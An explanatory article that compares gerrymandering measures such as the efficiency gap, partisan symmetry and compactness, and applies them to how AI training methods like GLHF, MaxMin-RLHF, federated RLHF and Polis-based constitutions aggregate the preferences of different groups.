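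On a third measure, which Aybas and colleagues derive from their own seat-allocation rules, the Republican average is 29 per cent above the Democratic one. They also found twelve cases of maps challenged or struck down in court among the most extreme tenth of efficiency gaps, compared with six among the most extreme tenth of proportional gaps. This does not show that the efficiency gap is better at finding unfair maps, because litigants and judges have used it, and the court cases involved many different legal claims.

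### Objections to the efficiency gap

The winner's bonus can make the efficiency gap give odd results. Aybas and colleagues describe a party with 75 per cent of the vote in each of 12 districts. It wins every seat and a quarter of voters have no representative of their party, yet the efficiency gap is zero. In another example, a party has 51 per cent of the vote in three districts and 21 per cent in seven. It wins three of the ten seats with 30 per cent of the total vote, which is exactly proportional, but the efficiency gap is 20 points in its favour.

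Chambers, Miller and Sobel criticised the bonus in 2017. Stephanopoulos and McGhee defended it the next year, arguing that both parties should waste equal numbers of votes and that seats should respond strongly to changes in the vote. District elections often give the winner a bonus, so a zero gap can be a more realistic target than proportionality, but being common does not necessarily make the bonus fair.

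The measure also becomes unreliable when one side is very popular. A party cannot win more than 100 per cent of the seats, so if it has over 79 per cent of the vote, no map can bring the efficiency gap within 8 points of zero. If X has 90 per cent support and wins every group, its score is −0.3, the same as in Map C, where X loses despite having more supporters.

### Equal districts, neat shapes and equal waste

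A neat shape is weak evidence that a district was drawn fairly, although people often look for gerrymandering in the shapes of districts. In *Partisan gerrymandering with geographically compact districts*, Alexeev and Mixon (2017) argue that detecting it may require measures such as the efficiency gap as well as geometry. In a second paper, they showed that it can be impossible to draw districts with both neat shapes and a small efficiency gap.

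Alexeev and Mixon (2017), in *An impossibility theorem for gerrymandering*, consider three requirements for any method of drawing districts:

- Each district has roughly the same number of voters.
- No district has a very long perimeter for its area.
- When the parties have nearly equal support, the efficiency gap stays at least slightly below its maximum of one half.

"An Impossibility Theorem for Gerrymandering" proves that no method can always draw districts that have nearly equal populations, are compact, and keep the efficiency gap within bounds, however loosely a court sets the limits. The proof spreads both parties evenly over the map, so that every small square has slightly more A-supporters than B-supporters. A large, compact district consists mostly of whole squares, so A wins it. A wins every district, B wastes all its votes, and the efficiency gap is close to one half. Only a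 district with a long, winding border could collect enough B-supporters for B to win it.

In their illustration, five of every nine voters support A. A simple program that ignored party drew five compact districts, and A won them all, which gave an efficiency gap of more than 38 per cent. When the mathematicians drew districts by hand to help B, they cut the gap to about 2 per cent. But one of the new districts scored only 0.12 on a standard measure of compactness, on which a circle scores 1. Every district in the first map had scored over 0.70.

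The theorem applies to any measure, including proportionality, that forbids a slight majority from winning every district. Alexeev and Mixon accept that real populations are seldom so evenly mixed. If one party's supporters all lived in the west and the other's in the east, neat districts with a small gap would be easy to draw. *Alleviating partisan gerrymandering* (2018) proves that minimising the efficiency gap is computationally hard in the worst case, but the software it describes found maps with acceptable gaps in practice.

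Compactness matters only for groups based on territory, so the designer of an AI system can avoid the theorem by grouping people another way. But the even mixing of views behind the theorem can still produce lopsided results. If people are placed in large random groups, for example, a small majority wins almost every group.

### Objections to the symmetry measures

An election result can be extreme even when the mean-median difference is close to zero. DeFord and Veomett describe a party with 49 per cent of the vote in 19 districts and 89 per cent in one. With 51 per cent of the vote overall, it wins one of the 20 seats, but its mean-median difference is only −0.02. Partisan bias shows the imbalance more clearly, at −0.45. In tests on 18 US maps, however, both measures failed to detect some extreme seat totals, and DeFord and Veomett advise against relying on either alone.

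The sign of the mean-median difference can also mislead about which party a map favours. Utah has four congressional districts, and Republicans won 71.55 per cent of the vote in its 2016 Senate election. Suppose a map gives Republicans 48, 78, 79 and 81.2 per cent. Democrats win one seat, the most they can realistically hope for, but the median is 78.5 per cent and the mean is 71.55, so the difference is about 7 points in favour of Republicans. About 6 per cent of the maps in DeFord and colleagues' Utah ensemble gave Democrats a seat, and all of those showed this pattern. All the maps with good symmetry scores gave Republicans all four seats. In 2018, Utah's voters approved a law that made symmetry one of the tests for new maps, though the legislature later repealed parts of it.

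Supporters of symmetry answer the Utah example by limiting where the method applies. Bernard Grofman and Gary King wrote in 2007 that they meant it for places where either party could win, and suggested a range of 40 to 60 per cent of the vote. DeFord and colleagues reply that only about half the states fall within that range. They also found problems within it, as in Texas, where Republicans had 58 per cent of the vote and most of the maps with unusually many Democratic seats had mean-median scores that favoured Republicans.

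Part of this dispute is about definitions. DeFord and colleagues treat a gerrymander as a map that gives one party an extreme number of seats, and count a score as wrong if it indicates that the map favors the other party. Supporters of symmetry ask whether each party would win the other's seat total if their vote shares were swapped, and a map can fail that test without an extreme seat total. The practical objection remains, because the test requires a guess about an election that never took place.

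These differences matter once a measure has legal force. In 2021, the House of Representatives passed a bill against maps likely to favour a party by more than one seat in smaller states, or two in larger ones. The bill listed the efficiency gap, partisan asymmetry and the mean-median difference among the acceptable measures. The two sides in a dispute over Map B could therefore have argued from different accepted measures, with the mapmaker citing the efficiency gap to deny favouring X and an opponent citing the mean-median difference to argue that the map did.

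### From parties to value blocs

Value blocs take the place of parties in an AI system, but they are much less stable. A party has the same name in every district and at every election, but the people who want a chatbot to discuss euthanasia frankly may not be the ones who want it to avoid swearing. A score for a single question therefore cannot show that a design systematically favours anyone. To test for that, a designer first has to identify a set of people or values that recurs across questions.

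An AI system may also have nothing equivalent to seats. If it gives one default answer, the groups' verdicts are only a step in the calculation, so Maps A and B are equivalent despite efficiency gaps of +0.3 and −0.1. Seat measures apply more directly if the system varies its replies, because S can then stand for the share of replies that give each answer.

Some questions have three or more plausible answers, which two-party measures cannot handle. On others, people split 90 to 10, and the efficiency gap gives the misleading score described above. Uniform swing is hard to interpret when a developer asks each question once and has no earlier results to show how opinion moves.

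### A proposed test over many questions

The following test is a proposal adapted from partisan symmetry and map ensembles, not an established method. It relies on an AI developer's one advantage over an election analyst, the ability to ask people hundreds of questions. Some answers will get just under half the pooled vote and others just over half, so the developer can observe both situations instead of assuming a swing.

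The developer first fixes the groups and a list of two-answer questions, then chooses a trait that might define a lasting bloc, such as religious observance. For each question, the "observant answer" is the one that observant people chose more often than other people did. The developer then counts the questions on which grouping reverses the pooled result. Suppose the figures are as follows.

| Pooled support for the observant answer | Questions | Reversals | Effect of each reversal |
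|---|---|---|---|
| 40 to 50% | 60 | 15 | The observant answer wins |
| 50 to 60% | 60 | 5 | The observant answer loses |

Grouping turns 15 of the observant answer's narrow defeats into victories (25 per cent) and 5 of its narrow victories into defeats (8 per cent). If all 120 questions were equally likely to produce a reversal, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 2.6 per cent of the time. The design therefore probably favours observant people.

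Separating the two rows is important. If the observant answer usually lost the pooled count, it would have more chances to gain from a reversal than to lose from one, and the raw totals would exaggerate its advantage. The questions in the two rows should also be equally close on average. The developer should count ten versions of one question as a single piece of evidence, because they aren't independent. Testing many traits will produce some false alarms, so it helps to choose the traits in advance and repeat the test on new questions.

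An ensemble can help explain an advantage. The developer reruns the count with, say, 1,000 other plausible groupings and records the difference between the two reversal rates each time. In the example, that difference is about 17 percentage points. If most alternatives give a similar figure, the advantage comes from how opinion is distributed, like the Republican advantage in Florida's simulated districts. If almost none do, the developer's choice of groups is more likely the cause. Observant people benefit in both cases, but only the second result suggests that someone picked the groups to help them.

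### What a pooled count guarantees

A pooled count cannot reverse its own result, so it passes this test. With two answers and equal weights, it is also perfectly symmetric because it meets May's neutrality condition.

A single pool does not guarantee proportionality. If 60 per cent of people want X and the system always answers X, the proportional gap is +0.4 and the efficiency gap is +0.3. Map A has the same scores because there, too, the larger bloc gets everything. A permanent minority can lose on every question even though each count is symmetric. Whether that is a systematic advantage in Baum's sense depends on the standard the designer has adopted.

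A system that varies its replies can come closer to proportionality. In the idealised RLHF example, raising β, the strength of the training, from 1 to 2 increases X's share of replies from 60 to 69 per cent, almost exactly the share that counts as fair under the efficiency gap. A developer who tunes β for other reasons also sets the size of the majority's bonus.

Symmetric counting also does not correct for differences in who takes part. Suppose 52 per cent of a population wants X, but X-supporters are 10 per cent less likely than Y-supporters to answer the survey. X then gets 49.4 per cent of the responses, so the pooled count selects Y. The proposed test would not detect this error, because it compares the grouped count with a pool of the same participants. The developer would have to compare the participants with the population to find it.

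## Designs that combine groups and a pool

Before combining groups with a pool, a designer can ask whether everyone needs the same answer. If 15 people want long replies and 10 want short ones, an AI system can give each person the length they prefer, so neither side has to accept the other's preference.

### Where people can receive different answers

Brodkey and colleagues give a simple argument for separate answers. Suppose a population has two equally common types of user, and each type values its own favourite response at 1 and the other type's favourite at 0. Any single response, or any fixed mix of the two, gives people an average value of ½. A system that knows each user's type can give everyone their favourite response, which they value at 1.

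This works for tone, length, formality and many other choices that affect only the person asking, but not for choices that affect other people, such as whether a self-driving car should speed. A developer also cannot settle a dispute over whether an AI should give dangerous instructions by giving them only to the people who want them.

Separate answers also need a reliable way to tell who belongs to which group, and people often disagree with the groups they belong to. If each country gets its own default and 60 per cent of a country wants X, the other 40 per cent still lose, as a minority would in a single pool.

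The leading developers let businesses and users adjust many defaults. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution lets companies that build products on Claude change its default behaviour within limits, and lets users make further changes within the limits those companies set. A short list of prohibitions applies to everyone. OpenAI's Model Spec similarly separates rules that nobody can override from defaults that developers or users can change. Under both documents, answers vary with what a business or user asks for rather than with a group's vote.

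### One method for many overlapping groups

A developer who wants to serve groups separately could train one model per group, but most people belong to several groups. Ten yes-or-no characteristics produce up to 1,024 combinations, and few datasets have enough people in each. Brodkey and colleagues' method, Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF), avoids splitting the data this way. The developer lists the groups beforehand, and training then repeats these steps:

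1. For each group, the program keeps a set of probabilities for the possible responses, along with a weight for the group.
2. When a user arrives, the program mixes the probabilities of all the groups that user belongs to, according to their weights.
3. It draws one response from the mix and another at random from the rest, and the user picks the better one.
4. It uses that choice to update the probabilities and weights of all the user's groups.

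The finished system averages the mixes from every round, so a new user only has to reveal their group memberships.

With enough data, GLHF's distortion for every listed group is at most the limit that Gölz and colleagues proved for the whole population, which is about 2.5 when choices have a reliability of s = 5. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members share a favourite response that the system is free to give. The error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from a group's members, so for the same error, a group with 1 per cent of the users needs a total sample ten times as large as a group with 10 per cent.

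Brodkey and colleagues ran two experiments, and in both they chose the groups after looking at a tenth of the data, which they had set aside for this purpose. The first, the coffee study, had 3,369 raters and six overlapping groups: everyone, plus groups based on age, coffee expertise, gender, having children and working from home. In the second, Claude Haiku 4.5 played 16 personas and rated six answers to the question "Why is the sky blue?", and the researchers combined these ratings into 1,497 simulated people.

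| Method | Worst group's distortion, coffee | Worst group's distortion, sky answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning from human feedback (pooled) | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Every option equally often | 1.12 | 1.74 |

Serving coffees at random was better for the worst-off group than either pooled method. Both pooled methods raised the population's average satisfaction but lowered it for several groups. Random choice did badly in the second study partly because two of the six answers were factually wrong. These results assume people always pick the option they rated higher, a case the theoretical guarantee does not cover. With realistic inconsistency added (s = 4), GLHF still did better than the pooled methods in both studies.

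The experiments had only four and six options, and the simulated people may disagree more neatly than real people do. Newer evidence also favours pooling. Brodkey and colleagues cite a 2026 analysis by Oko and others, which found that RLHF's distortion grows only in proportion to s if developers cap the learned scores and draw the compared responses from the original model. The exponential losses that Gölz and colleagues described don't apply under those conditions.

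### Correcting group verdicts towards the pooled result

When people must share a result, a designer can keep the groups but overrule some of their verdicts to bring the total closer to the pooled split. Aybas and colleagues worked out the best way to do this for two parties and districts of equal population. Their rules weigh two kinds of misrepresentation. Local misrepresentation is the number of people whose own district goes to the side they oppose, measured in districts. Overall misrepresentation is the gap between the seats a side receives, S, and the seats its share of all votes would justify, ρ. The rule chooses the allocation with the smallest value of

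(1 − w) · local misrepresentation + w · |S − ρ|

where w is the weight on the overall result. When w is 0, each district goes to its local winner, as in first-past-the-post elections. When w is 1, the seats are as close to proportional as whole numbers allow. A side always receives the districts where it is strongest.

In Map C, the five groups have 5, 4, 2, 2 and 2 X-supporters, so X wins two groups, although its 15 supporters among the 25 people would justify three. The designer could correct this by giving X one of the groups where it has two supporters out of five.

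- Locally, two X-supporters are now on the winning side of their group and three Y-supporters are not. One more person is misrepresented, which is 0.2 of a group.
- Overall, X now has three groups, exactly its proportional share, so the gap falls from 1 to 0.

The change is worthwhile if w × 1 > (1 − w) × 0.2, or w > 1/6. X then has three groups to Y's two, and the inversion disappears.

The same calculation gives a general cutoff. With φ = w/(1 − w), an underrepresented side gains any district where it has at least (1 − φ)/2 of the vote, until it reaches its proportional total. At w = 1/6, φ is 0.2 and the cutoff is 40 per cent. The cutoff is higher for a side's last seat if it comes only from rounding up, because that seat closes less of the gap.

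| | Groups for X when w is below 1/6 | Groups for X when w is above 1/6 |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 5 | 3 |
| Map B | 3 | 3 |
| Map C | 2 | 3 |

In Map A, Y has 40 per cent support in every group, so the two groups it is owed switch from X to Y at the same weight. Once w is above 1/6, X gets exactly three groups however these 25 people are divided into five groups of five.

Closer splits need a much larger correction. If X has 13 supporters, split 5, 5, 1, 1 and 1 across the groups, its proportional share is 2.6 groups. Giving it a third group reduces the gap only from 0.6 to 0.4, but leaves three more people outvoted in their group. Y therefore keeps its majority of groups until w reaches 3/4.

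Aybas and colleagues proved that w = 1 is the only weight at which nobody can gain seats by redrawing districts. Smaller weights still limit how much a mapmaker can gain. If a party's proportional share is ρ seats and k is at least ρ + 1, no map can give the party k seats when w is greater than 1 − k/(2ρ). For example, a party with 60 per cent of the total vote across five districts can't win all five seats if w is above 1/6, or four seats if w is above 1/3, however large the districts are.

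### The cost of overruling a group

Any correction can make one group's verdict depend on votes in another. Suppose X has 100, 80, 42, 40 and 38 per cent support in five large groups, and w is 0.2. X wins the first three. If X's support in the fourth group then rises from 40 to 45 per cent, X wins that group instead of the third, which goes to Y although none of its members changed their minds. Aybas and colleagues proved that first-past-the-post is the only rule in the family under which a side can never lose a district because it gained support.

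Their figures for the 2024 House elections show that a small correction would be enough to switch a seat in some states. In California, where Republicans had fewer seats than their vote share justified, the first seat would switch to them at a weight of 0.0009. In Texas, where Democrats were underrepresented, the first seat would switch at 0.125, a weight at which California would already have switched ten. The first switch depends on the overrepresented party's narrowest win, so one close race can make the required weight very low.

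Aybas and colleagues also derive the formula from voters' own interests, assuming that people care both about who represents their district and about their party's share of the whole delegation. The first concern makes sense for a member of Congress, who answers letters and looks after local projects. It makes much less sense for an AI system with one default answer, because everyone gets that answer whatever their own group chose. This suggests a weight of 1. With two answers and an odd number of equal groups, a weight of 1 always gives more groups to the answer with more supporters, so the designer could have used a pooled count instead. The correction is more useful for a standing council of delegates who represent their groups on many questions.

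### Several seats per group

A designer can also let each group report more than one winner. In a multi-member district, voters elect several representatives under a rule that gives minorities a share of the seats. One such rule is the single transferable vote. Voters rank the candidates, those who reach a quota win, and their surplus votes pass to the voters' next choices. With three seats, a bloc needs just over a quarter of the vote to win one seat, just over half to win two, and just over three quarters to win all three.

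Suppose each of the five groups sends three delegates to a council of 15.

| | Delegates for X from each group | Total for X |
|---|---|---|
| Map A | 2, 2, 2, 2, 2 | 10 of 15 |
| Map B | 3, 3, 3, 0, 0 | 9 of 15 |
| Map C | 3, 3, 1, 1, 1 | 9 of 15 |

X has 60 per cent of the people and gets between 60 and 67 per cent of the delegates on these maps. No division of the 25 people into groups of five gives Y a majority, because its 10 supporters can win at most seven delegates.

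If each group has k seats, a bloc needs slightly more than 1/(k + 1) of a group's votes for every seat it wins there. With many groups, the smallest share of people that can win a majority of seats is therefore about

k / (2(k + 1))

| Seats per group | Smallest winning bloc, with many large groups |
|---|---|
| 1 | 25% |
| 3 | 37.5% |
| 5 | 41.7% |
| 9 | 45% |

Giving each group more seats lets it report its margin more precisely. If every group could report its exact split, the design would be a pooled count with subtotals.

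Nikhil Garg and colleagues tested the idea on the US House of Representatives in *Combatting Gerrymandering with Social Choice*. They had a computer draw districts with different numbers of seats, either to make the results as proportional as possible or to help one party as much as possible. With three-member districts and the single transferable vote, a fair-minded mapmaker could achieve proportional results in every state, apart from rounding. A partisan mapmaker could gain much less than with single-member districts. The simulations rely on past voting patterns, but parties might campaign differently under a new system. To allow such districts, Congress would have to change a 1967 law that requires single-member districts.

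An AI developer can add the extra delegates with almost no work, because it can calculate them from judgements it already has. But the people in a multi-member district still need to have something in common, or there is no reason to group them.

### Agreement across opinion groups

The designs above all decide between rival answers. The consultation platform Polis can instead be used to look for statements that every group accepts. Participants write statements and vote to agree, disagree or pass on other people's. The software clusters the participants, then scores each statement by what its developers call group-informed consensus:

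score = the product, over all groups, of (number who agree + 1) / (number who voted + 2)

The added 1 and 2 pull small groups' results towards one half, so two or three votes can't produce a score of 0 or 1. Because the formula multiplies the groups' rates of agreement, a statement that one group rejects scores badly even if that group is small.

Suppose 80 people are in one cluster and 20 are in another, and everyone votes on three statements, K, L and M. The last column shows the scores if the software instead splits the larger cluster into two groups of 40 with identical opinions.

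| Statement | Agree, of 80 | Agree, of 20 | Pooled agreement | Score with two clusters | Score with three clusters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 78 | 2 | 80% | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| L | 56 | 14 | 70% | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| M | 76 | 9 | 85% | 0.43 | 0.39 |

L ranks last in a pooled count but first with two clusters, because both accept it. With three clusters, M overtakes L even though no votes have changed, because the larger cluster's opinion now enters the product twice. The formula therefore protects the minority, but whoever sets the number of clusters can still change the result.

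It is also little help on questions where the groups want opposite things. If all 80 people in one group support X and all 20 in the other support Y, both answers score below 0.05. A developer can leave the question out of the system's principles, but the model will still have to respond when a user raises it.

### Collective Constitutional AI

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research non-profit, used the software Polis to write a set of principles for a language model. About 1,000 Americans contributed more than 1,100 statements and cast over 38,000 votes. The software, rather than Anthropic or the participants, assigned people to two opinion groups. Anthropic's researchers then chose statements with high group-informed consensus, merged overlapping ones and reworded them for training.

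They trained one model on the public's principles and compared it with another trained on principles Anthropic had written. About half of the ideas in the two sets overlapped. The models performed about equally well on tests of language understanding and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in nine categories, such as age and disability. These tests don't measure whether participants thought the public's model followed their principles, or whether a pooled ranking of the same votes would have produced a different model.

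The project had a small effect on Anthropic's products. In 2024, the company added a principle from this research, about respecting disability rights, to the constitution for its Claude 3 models. It consulted outside reviewers for the January 2026 constitution.

### Training for the worst-off group

If no answer is acceptable to everyone, a developer can train the model to do as well as possible for whichever group fares worst. Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues introduced this approach in 2024 as MaxMin-RLHF. The developer fits a separate reward model to each group's comparisons. During training, the program estimates each group's average reward and adjusts the language model to raise the lowest one. It uses the same penalty on drift as standard RLHF.

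Suppose the 15 X-supporters and 10 Y-supporters each value their own answer at 1 and the other at 0. Maximising the average gives X every time. Maximising the minimum gives each answer half the time, because any other mix leaves one group with less than 0.5. If both groups value a compromise at 0.55, maximising the minimum gives the compromise, while maximising the average still gives X, which averages 0.6.

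The groups' sizes have no effect on this result. One Y-supporter among 25 people would also get Y half the time if the developer listed that person as a group. A designer who thinks larger blocs deserve more influence will see this as a defect. It also gives people a strong reason to seek recognition as a separate group. The method may also protect nobody if the developer lists the wrong groups. For example, if the developer groups people by sex, and 60 per cent of both men and women want X, then X is best for both groups and the Y-supporters lose as they would in a pool.

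The groups' rewards must also be on a common scale. The Bradley–Terry model uses only the differences between scores, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change that group's predicted choices, but it can change which group appears worst off. A developer has to choose a zero point for each group because comparisons alone can't determine it.

### When the worst-off group is small

A group with few members supplies few comparisons, so its reward model may be inaccurate. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) identified this as MaxMin-RLHF's main weakness. The error in a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group, so a minority that needs protection may get a model trained on an inaccurate estimate of its preferences.

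The alternative, SharedRep-RLHF, assumes that groups share some standards. For instance, everyone may want a correct answer but disagree about its length. The method uses all the comparisons to learn a set of common traits, then learns how much each group cares about each trait. The training still aims to help the worst-off group.

Mukherjee and colleagues tested both methods on simulated groups. They randomly divided existing datasets into a majority and a minority and used a formula to set each side's preferences. In a film-review task, the majority's formula rewarded short text, while the minority's rewarded positive text and, to a lesser extent, short text. In a mathematics task, both formulas gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority's mainly rewarded brevity and the minority's mainly rewarded step-by-step explanation. The table shows how the trained models' responses scored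 on the minority's formula.

| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, MaxMin | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.317 | 0.277 |
| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |
| Training on the true preferences | 0.808 | 0.808 | 0.415 | 0.415 |

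SharedRep-RLHF did better in every film-review test, and in mathematics when the minority made up 10 per cent of the data or less. It did worse in mathematics at 15 and 20 per cent, where the minority supplied enough comparisons for a separate model to work better. MaxMin's mathematics score was higher with a 1 per cent minority than with 5 or 10 per cent, so group size was not the only thing affecting the results.

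The experiments used small models. By design, the minority in each task shared part of the majority's taste, which favours a method built to find shared traits. The table also has no ordinary pooled model, so it shows which way of protecting a minority worked better but not how much either improved on RLHF.

A developer can also set a minimum level of welfare instead of always favouring the worst-off group. Brodkey and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Latham and Moharrami that maximises the whole population's welfare as long as each protected group stays above a fixed minimum. This gives large groups more influence once the minimum is met, but someone has to choose the protected groups and the minimum.

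### Average, minimum and maximum in federated training

Federated RLHF is for groups that cannot or will not share their raw data, such as hospitals or national agencies. A central server sends out possible responses, each group scores them with its own reward model, and the server combines the scores to train one language model. The server never receives any individual's comparisons. It needs a rule for combining the groups' scores, and the three simplest rules can each choose a different response.

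| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Average | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 | **0.60** | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 | **0.5** | 0.5 |
| c | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.47 | 0.2 | **1.0** |

Using the average selects *a*, which two groups like and the third dislikes. Using the minimum selects *b*, which every group finds tolerable. Using the maximum selects *c*, the favourite of one enthusiastic group, and so does not protect the others.

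Each rule also gives groups a reason to exaggerate. A group can get its favourite under the maximum by reporting a very high score, or block a response under the minimum by reporting a very low one. If Group 2 falsely scored *b* and *c* at 0, the minimum would select *a*, its favourite. The server can limit scores to a fixed range, but this does not stop Group 2, because its false scores are within the range. Checking the scores against the group's comparisons would require some access to the data that federated training is meant to keep private.

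In 2025, Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki compared the three rules on question-answering tasks. They also tried an adaptive rule, which changes each group's weight during training according to how well the model has served that group. They reported that it was consistently fairer across groups and about as good at matching preferences overall. An adaptive rule also gives a group a reason to report that the model is serving it badly.

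### Minority protection without a list of groups

All the designs that protect groups require someone to decide which groups exist. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024), in *Policy Aggregation*, consider a rule that avoids this, the proportional veto core, which the economist Hervé Moulin first proposed for elections. Under this rule, any x per cent of the people should be able to veto x per cent of the options. Coalitions form wherever people agree, so nobody has to assign people to groups beforehand.

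A coalition with a share v of the people can block an option if all its members prefer more than a share 1 − v of the options to that option. Suppose the 25 people are choosing among ten responses, numbered from most cautious to most frank. The bloc of 15 prefers caution and ranks the responses from 1 to 10, while the other 10 people rank them from 10 to 1.

- The larger bloc has 60 per cent of the people, so it can block any response if it prefers more than four others to it. This removes responses 6 to 10.
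- The smaller bloc has 40 per cent, so it needs to prefer more than six others. This removes responses 1 to 3.

Responses 4 and 5 remain. A pooled majority vote would choose response 1, and training for the worst-off group might settle on one near the middle. The veto core gives the minority influence in proportion to its size, and moving people between districts or clusters cannot change its result.

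A developer could instead manipulate the result through the list of options. If it adds ten slightly different versions of response 10, the larger bloc may use up its vetoes on them and be unable to block other options. Alamdari and colleagues avoid a hand-picked list by treating every possible policy, meaning every rule for how the AI system acts in each situation, as an option. They measure a coalition's veto power by the fraction of all possible policies it can block. Only the order of each person's preferences counts, so doubling one person's reward scores has no effect and the method needs no common scale.

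The method was developed for decision problems with a fixed set of situations and actions, in which a computer can estimate the size of the space. A language model can produce so many different responses that a developer would have to work with a sample of them, and the result would depend on how the developer drew the sample.
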